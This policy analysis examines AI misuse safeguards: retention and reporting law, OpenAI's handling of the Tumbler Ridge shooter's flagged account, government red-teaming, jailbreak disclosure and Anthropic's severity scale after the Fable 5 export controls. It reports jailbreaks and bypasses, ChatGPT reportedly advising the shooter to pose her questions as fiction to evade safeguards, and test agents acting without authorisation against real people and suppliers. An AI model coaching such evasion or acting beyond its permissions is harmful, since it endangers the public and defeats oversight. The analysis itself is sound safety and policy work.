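A classifier can block a dangerous answer without keeping a copy of it, but the developer needs a record of earlier requests to notice an attack split across several days. The developer could keep only the flags, but a reviewer who can't read the conversation will struggle to tell whether the user is a penetration tester or a thief.

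Anthropic introduced a rule with Fable 5 to keep conversations for 30 days. OpenAI has long had a similar default for businesses that use its API. A 30-day limit protects users from indefinite storage, but an attacker could spread an attack over several months. Developers can partly address this by keeping suspicious material for longer. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy guidance for consumers allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and classifier scores for up to seven.

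The 30-day rule conflicts with zero-retention agreements, under which a developer deletes a customer's data as soon as it returns the answer. Law firms and hospitals want such agreements because their prompts may contain clients' secrets or patients' records. Under the rule, they have to trust that Anthropic will read the stored data only to look for misuse and that nobody will steal it.

Anthropic is planning storage that customers control. This would give a hospital more say over who reads its records, but Anthropic would need some assurance that a dishonest customer couldn't delete evidence of misuse. The company had not announced a launch by early December 2026, so for now customers must accept Anthropic's storage, obtain an exemption or do without the features that depend on it.

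### What developers must report, and when

The table compares the main reporting duties. New York's is not yet in force.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual abuse material (18 U.S.C. 2258A) | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material or certain related crimes | As soon as reasonably possible | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) |
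| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
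| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Promptly | Police or judicial authorities |
| China, Interim Measures, Article 14 | Discovery that a user is using the service for illegal activities | None stated | The relevant authorities |

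US law on child sexual abuse material comes closest to requiring developers to report a flag. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. About 84 per cent came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images. A match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's estimate of someone's intent, because a person has already identified the original image. Another 2,018 reports began with a classifier that screens for new material.

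The statute does not require a company to search for such material, but a developer that checks uploads will find more cases that it must report. A developer may have almost nothing to report if it never checks. Anthropic has chosen to check, at least in the products it runs itself.

Under the EU Code, a serious incident is one in which the model's involvement leads, directly or indirectly, to serious harm. Once the developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to send a first report on serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

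SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

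A flagged request fits none of these definitions. If a classifier stops someone from obtaining instructions for a nerve agent, the developer does not have to tell California, however serious the user seemed. The state's 24-hour deadline applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred. Even a ransomware attack that shuts down one hospital would probably fall short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, though it could require a report under the EU Code if a patient died.

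One practical reason to wait for an incident is the number of false alarms. In the earlier example, fewer than one in 100 flagged requests was harmful, so an agency that received all of them would spend nearly all its time on innocent people. But waiting for harm under these laws means that the authorities often learn about a dangerous user too late to stop her.

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is an exception because it covers likely future crimes as well as past ones. Like Article 17, it applies only to hosting services, so it may not cover most chatbot conversations. Anthropic accepts that some features of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its use of automated detection and user reports to enforce its rules on those features. If private conversations also count as hosted information, a developer in the EU might have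 to report a credible threat that it could legally leave unreported in California.

### China's rules on users

Article 14 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to act when they discover a user engaging in illegal activities, even if nobody has been hurt. The provider must take measures such as warning the user, limiting what they can do, or suspending or ending their service. It must also keep the records and report the user to the authorities.

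Under February 2024 requirements from TC260, the committee behind China's refusal tests, providers should check what users type and take measures such as suspending service if someone enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. Obvious attempts to make the model generate such content also count.

With a rule this simple, users and staff know exactly when to expect a suspension, but mistaken flags count as proof of misuse. Suppose a historian sends 50 prompts a day on sensitive subjects, and the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of them at random. She has about a one in ten chance of reaching five flags on any given day. Someone who rewords a wrongly blocked question twice could reach the limit in a few minutes.

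Chinese law also prohibits some political speech, such as inciting separatism. The same reporting duty could therefore apply to a critic of the government as well as someone planning a poisoning, and users can't know in advance how a provider will interpret their words.

### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in 2025 for conversations involving gun violence. After human review, the company closed the account that June for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities", as BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports.

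OpenAI did not call the police because its reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", according to O'Leary. People suing the company dispute this account. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's allegation that reviewers considered the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs refer to two such reviewers. The mother of a wounded girl put the number at 12 employees in a statement quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). No court has yet tested either figure.

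OpenAI's privacy policy for Canadian users let it share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, but did not require it to. The obstacle to reporting was the company's own requirement that violence be imminent. In June 2025, the attack was still eight months away, so a reviewer could have thought the user dangerous and still honestly concluded that violence was not imminent.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. By banning her without referring her to the authorities, OpenAI let her know it had noticed her but warned no one who could have visited her home.

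O'Leary told the ministers that OpenAI had since made its referral rule more flexible. A conversation no longer has to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack to suggest a risk of imminent violence, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. Under the new rule, OpenAI would have referred the banned account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

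In a letter dated 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago". OpenAI therefore seems to have started loosening its rule before the attack. If so, it had either not finished or not applied the new rule to old cases. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him that reassessments were already under way.

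In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described the effect of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). If that is accurate, ChatGPT should have refused, and the failure began before anyone considered calling the police.

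### What Canada's government has proposed

Canada's main legislative response is Bill C-34. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* says that chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and take emergency measures in a crisis. *Bill C-34*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, adds that the companies would have to publish any protocols for alerting the police to serious risks, and disclose how often they alert the police.

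The bill therefore appears to make companies disclose their thresholds without setting one for them. The law professor Geist (2026) recommended something similar in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, soon after the shooting. If two companies published their rules and referral counts, outsiders could at least see whether one was far more reluctant to call the police.

The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that the bill would make chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police. Because the duties are unclear and penalties could reach 3 per cent of global revenue, a company might report a doubtful case to protect itself. According to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026), the bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 19 November and also needed the Senate's approval.

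British Columbia wants changes to the Criminal Code as well. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor, agreed that existing offences together with Bill C-34 would be enough.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has had trouble getting basic information from OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the commissioner's office asked the company in February about its policies and its interactions with the shooter, opened an investigation in June and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI has asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review that order.

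### Did OpenAI have a duty to warn?

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting from families, survivors, the school district and the province. British Columbia alleges negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Premier David Eby blamed 30 new suits in September on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

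On 18 November, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss all the cases. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The First Amendment argument fits the claims about what ChatGPT wrote better than the claim that OpenAI's staff should have warned the police.

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. California courts ruled in the 1970s that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

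The comparison is imperfect because a therapist knows her patients and is trained to judge them, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI had a written record of the conversations, and its staff examined them. If the plaintiffs can prove that reviewers judged the threat credible, the company will find it harder to argue that it could not have known.

A ruling against OpenAI could affect every developer that uses human review. Some would probably report many more users. Others might review fewer conversations, since it is harder to accuse a company of ignoring a warning it never saw. A court could discourage this by considering what a careful developer should have found, as well as what OpenAI knew.

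The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not decided whether such a duty exists. On 3 December, she ruled that most of the conversations quoted in the lawsuits must become public. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she rejected OpenAI's arguments about the police investigation, a US law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. She let the company hide only one name and passages with practical instructions for making explosives or other weapons, and set 8 December as the date for filing the rest.

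The order should let outsiders compare OpenAI's explanation with at least part of what its reviewers saw. It also shows that something a user typed in private can later appear in a public court file if the developer keeps the conversation for safety.

### Earlier warnings and false accusations

Nobody can yet know whether one phone call could have prevented the shooting, as British Columbia claims. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* mentions unanswered questions about earlier police contact with the family over mental health and firearms. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded the police to act on what they already knew, or they might have recorded it without acting. The police investigation and a planned coroner's inquest may answer some of these questions.

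There is still a strong case for a lower threshold when trained reviewers have read the conversations and believe that someone is in danger. Police can respond to a referral without making an arrest, and they can check whether the person has access to guns or has made other threats, which a developer cannot do.

A reporting rule that would have caught one killer will also catch many people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. If its review process refers 90 of them to the police, along with one in every 100,000 other users, the police will receive about 5,090 names, of which 5,000 belong to innocent people. Some will be novelists, and others will be people in distress who described a violent thought because it frightened them.

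A mistaken referral does more harm than a mistaken fallback. Armed officers may visit someone in a mental health crisis, and a police record may outlast the misunderstanding. If users expect this, they may stop confiding in chatbots, and developers will lose the chance to calm them down or direct them to a helpline. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, the cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026) warns that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also objects to a reporting threshold that nobody outside the company can examine.

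The number of referrals would not be enough to judge a developer's threshold for referring users to the police. A company that reported 5,000 users might be saving lives or wasting police time. Police forces could tell developers how many referrals led them to a real threat, and developers could publish that share without naming anyone. Developers would also need to check a sample of the cases their reviewers decided not to refer, because the Tumbler Ridge account would have appeared in the records only as a ban.

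## Who decides whether the safeguards are strong enough?

Frontier developers usually decide for themselves whether their safeguards are strong enough for a release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leadership made the decision on the recommendation of the company's Safety Advisory Group. Government institutes and private firms often test safeguards, but under voluntary agreements that give them no power to stop a release. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, because of a reported way around its safeguards. The government did not publish a standard that the safeguards had failed to meet.

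### What government testers examine

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. Its partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2024 and continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

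Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have fewer safeguards or none. Testing such a version shows the most that an attacker could get from the model. To find out how much an attacker would get from the released version, testers have to leave the safeguards on and try to get past them.

The UK's AI Security Institute does both kinds of test. When it measures what a model can do, it gives the model access to the open internet and disables some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, agents in one of these tests took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened its security.

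The AI Security Institute's red team tests safeguards by trying to get past them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises two years of this work and finds that safeguards are improving, but that every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. In April 2026, the red team found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

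### Findings on Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The institute had only a short time with Fable 5. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on launch day that his team had found a jailbreak that got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours of access. After two more days, it sometimes also worked on tasks in which the model took several harmful steps with software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

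Three weeks later, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That may still be accurate, because developers and testers have not agreed how many kinds of harmful request a jailbreak must unlock, or how reliably, to count as universal.

CAISI's opinion of Fable 5 is publicly known only from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after a change in June and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has no known public assessment of Astra.

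The UK AI Security Institute's main published finding on Astra concerns misalignment. Its *Updates on AISI's work* records that in simulations Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during the tests, according to The Next Web, so the result doesn't show whether the classifiers would stop a criminal who asked for such an attack.

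Private testers have produced more evidence about misuse of Astra, and OpenAI published all of it. Four red-teaming firms attacked the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI gave them "grey-box" access, so they could see which stage of the system had blocked a request, which ordinary users can't. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which were that it unlock something OpenAI's policies prohibit and leave the model able to do the work well.

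OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company says it has mitigated them. The internal testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, and one part of their work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computation on high-end chips. An outside team may find nothing because it had less access and computing power.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly halved the share of dangerous requests that got an answer. But it also refused 4.7 per cent of the benign requests, up from 1 per cent. OpenAI reports that in its general safety tests, by contrast, Astra improved on both measures.

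### The UK institute's method for judging safeguards

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposed a five-step method for developers. The developer first turns its usage policy into a requirement for its safeguards. For example, a rule against carrying out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. The developer should also state which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. A company might decide that its safeguards must stop a moderately skilled criminal with a paid account from getting a working exploit.

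The company then lists the safeguards it will rely on. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, stop someone with access to the model from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep people who would misuse the model from using it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time, for instance by retraining a classifier after someone reports a new jailbreak.

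Next, the company gathers evidence that the safeguards work. It can have people attack them, test them on fixed sets of requests, or use other AI models to search for weaknesses. The institute wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or assess what the company collected. Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the company also plans regular retests.

In the last step, the company uses the evidence and its retesting plan to argue in writing that its safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. The AI Security Institute would like companies to show this argument to outsiders for criticism and perhaps publish a redacted version. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* followed in May 2025 with an example of such an argument, known as a safety case.

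This method makes gaps in the evidence easier to notice. If the company had tested its classifier only on single questions, a reader could see that it had no evidence about a criminal who spreads an attack over several days. But the institute sets no pass mark, so the developer still decides whether its safeguards are strong enough. None of the five steps requires the developer to count the harmless requests it blocks, and neither does Anthropic's promise to keep its classifiers robust.

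### Embedded evaluators and bug bounties

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

An embedded evaluator could see what a visiting red team can't, such as how often staff change a classifier's threshold and what misuse they later find in real traffic. The evaluators' independence will depend largely on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can publish a critical finding without the company's consent. The pledges are voluntary, unlike the statutory audits due in Illinois from 2028.

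Developers also learn about jailbreaks from independent researchers, but many of those researchers have no good way to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that only Anthropic and OpenAI offer any concrete route. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Rich Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. He says his email included redacted evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

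Researchers must apply to join the bug bounties that Anthropic and OpenAI run for biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company grades their findings against criteria they can't see. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers need the company's express consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. It is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

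Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 differently from biology jailbreaks. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. It opened this channel after the US government had restricted Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that cyber has such a channel and biology doesn't more because of outside pressure than because of the severity of the risk.

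Under the proposal, every developer would accept reports all year, publish its grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. The dangerous prompts and answers would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, and alert every affected company and relevant government body at once. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models.

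The idea comes from ordinary software security, where CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated such reports since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond, and they may be reluctant because acknowledging a jailbreak creates a record that someone could later use against them in court.

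Both writers have experienced the problem themselves, but they also have a stake in the solution, since Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. A clearinghouse would also be an attractive target for thieves because it would hold many working jailbreaks in one place. But under the present arrangement, a researcher who refuses to sign an agreement must either stay silent or post a dangerous method online.

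### How the US government took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. US officials then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for specific exports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known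 use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The order did not fit the problem well, because it restricted only foreigners and an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. Americans also lost access to the model, but only because Anthropic had no way to tell them apart from foreigners. Export controls were probably attractive because the Commerce Department could impose them immediately, whereas no US law gave an official the power to order better classifiers.

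The two sides disagree about the hours before the order. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" and had not taken seriously the request to fix the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to the company replied that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. According to this source, officials gave no details in the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

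### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic says its tests showed that much weaker models could do the same work. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got past the outer part of the safety margin and reached only routine defensive work.

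Outsiders can check very little of this, because the full report is not public.

| Claim | Who makes it | Public support from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration | Anthropic | None known |
| The bypass allowed only routine defensive work | Anthropic | One outside expert agreed, after reading a copy that Anthropic gave her |
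| A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases | Anthropic | None known |
| The new classifier flags more harmless coding requests | Anthropic | None known, but the company had little reason to invent it |
| CAISI found the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | No known statement from CAISI |
| The bypass opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos | Administration officials | None known, and Anthropic denies it |

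The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the report showed "the model working as intended" for defence. She said Anthropic was not paying her. Her opinion is the best independent evidence for Anthropic's account, although it concerns what the report contained, not what else the technique might have made the model do.

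The administration's strongest argument is that it could not wait to find out whether the safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. According to the officials, Amazon and five other companies had found a way around the safeguards. If the workaround was as broad as the officials feared, every extra day the model stayed online could have helped attackers. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down.

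Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. On 12 June, the company said it had reviewed a demonstration involving a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It did not mention the exploit code until its 30 June account. The company may not have seen the whole report at first, but officials had reason not to rely on its initial assessment alone.

CNAS adds that attacks on safeguards had recently improved. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours attacking its classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK institute announced an automated technique that made such jailbreaks easier to find. A government aware of these developments could reasonably worry that a narrow bypass would soon become a broad one.

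The US government's response still looks inconsistent, because it issued no order after the universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April. Fable 5 was the more capable model, which might justify stricter treatment, but the government never explained why it treated the two models differently. The response also seriously hampered defenders, who lost access to the model for 19 days.

CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, before Anthropic released its test results. It criticised the lack of any settled process for assessing severity, without deciding who was right in this case. It proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and rate the danger. The government could then choose a proportionate response, from asking for a fix to cutting off public access. If this process had existed in June, officials could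 have checked within days whether Haiku 4.5 produced the same code.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

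The rating depends on four criteria. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Breadth measures how many kinds of target or attack it works for. Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain it.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model search for one type of flaw in programs that it should refuse to examine.

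| Criterion | What she finds | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model finds flaws that public tools miss, but half its reports are wrong, so an attacker still needs expertise | Middling |
| Breadth | It works on many programs, but only for one type of flaw | Low to middling |
| Ease of weaponization | It works at the first attempt, though the attacker must still write the exploit | Middling |
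| Discoverability | It took her months to find, and she told only the developer | Zero |

Adding the scores would probably put this jailbreak at CJS-1 or CJS-2. If she posted the prompt online, discoverability would rise to its maximum and the total might reach a higher level. If someone instead released a free scanner that found the same flaws, the capability gain would fall to zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

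Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if one of the discovered flaws was in software that millions of companies use, or if the developer had no quick way to block the prompt. The ban on lowering it prevents a company from arguing down an embarrassing score after calculating it, though the company can still choose low scores to begin with.

Anthropic's examples show how much a jailbreak's rating can depend on timing. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, just before the flaw became public in December 2021, the jailbreak would have rated highly. A jailbreak that did the same today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner can now detect the flaw. At the other extreme, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's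 safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, which Anthropic rates CJS-4.

### Objections to the scale, and its adoption so far

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new and would rate CJS-0. Anthropic developed the scale while disputing how serious the bypass was, so a sceptic might suspect that the criteria suit its case. Measuring danger against existing tools is sensible, but the calculation stops when capability gain scores zero, even if the same weakness might later let through something worse.

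Because severity is judged against existing tools, it also falls as those tools improve. The UK institute found that two recent open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A jailbreak that counted as serious in June could therefore drop to CJS-0 the following year even if the safeguards hadn't improved. The lower rating reflects that the jailbreak now helps an attacker less, but it could also let each developer excuse a weak classifier by pointing to other companies' models.

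Other proposals use some criteria that are not among Anthropic's four. CNAS rates how far a jailbreak holds up in long tasks, from a single answer to an agent working on its own. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scheme from the bug bounty company 0DIN, counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects. Under Anthropic's criteria, a prompt that worked on ten companies' products would score the same as one that worked only on Claude, if it gave attackers the same help on each.

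Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to help extend it beyond cybersecurity. Their main concern is who does the scoring, because a developer that has advertised its model's resistance to jailbreaks has an incentive to give a successful jailbreak a low score. Clearer criteria reduce this problem only if someone else can check the result.

There is no clear sign that another developer or a government has formally adopted Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks. On 1 September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system but did not name Anthropic's. Two days later, it described its own method for rating jailbreaks of Astra, which measures how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and then how much it weakens the model's performance. The two companies could therefore rate the same jailbreak differently.

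### Did the episode create a standard?

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release. It established a voluntary framework under which developers can offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026). It also set up a clearinghouse for government agencies to share information about software vulnerabilities.

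Several people told Fox Business that the government had presented Fable 5 to Anthropic as the first test of the order. The framework was voluntary, but the test ended with a compulsory licence. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners. The request may not have been legally binding, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company the government considered uncooperative.

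The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted export controls on Fable 5 in exchange for commitments from Anthropic. The company promised government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also agreed to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the fixes, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

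Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or if circumstances changed. These commitments therefore have a stronger sanction behind them than most voluntary ones. But if circumstances change, the government could restore the requirement even if Anthropic keeps every commitment.

Isaac Harris, director of the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters that there now appeared to be a process for setting standards for American models. Other developers can learn from it that they should offer the government early access, answer its calls quickly and be ready to retrain a classifier within days. But it remains unclear how severe a bypass must be to justify taking a model offline, or what blocking rate is good enough. Anthropic has called for these rules to become law and to apply equally to every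 frontier developer.

The way the dispute ended could also encourage developers to block too much. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the reported technique but interrupted ordinary programming more often, and nothing in the public account suggests that the government limited such false positives. Officials have less reason to limit them than to prevent attacks, because they are blamed for attacks they fail to prevent, while blocked requests affect users. Judging safeguards only by whether they can be bypassed would push every developer towards wider safety margins.

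The Commerce Department includes both CAISI, which tests models by agreement with developers, and the officials who can order restrictions on those models. This gives CAISI's findings more influence, but a developer may hesitate to show a weakness to testers whose colleagues can take its product off the market. CNAS's proposal to involve CAISI and the National Security Agency would not remove that concern. A written rule on which findings could lead to an order, and how long a developer has to fix a problem first, would help more.

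Harris also questioned how the government would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. If Anthropic's tests are correct, Kimi K2.7 could already produce the code that helped take Fable 5 offline. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same code from Kimi, while defenders who relied on Fable 5 for harder work had no equal replacement.
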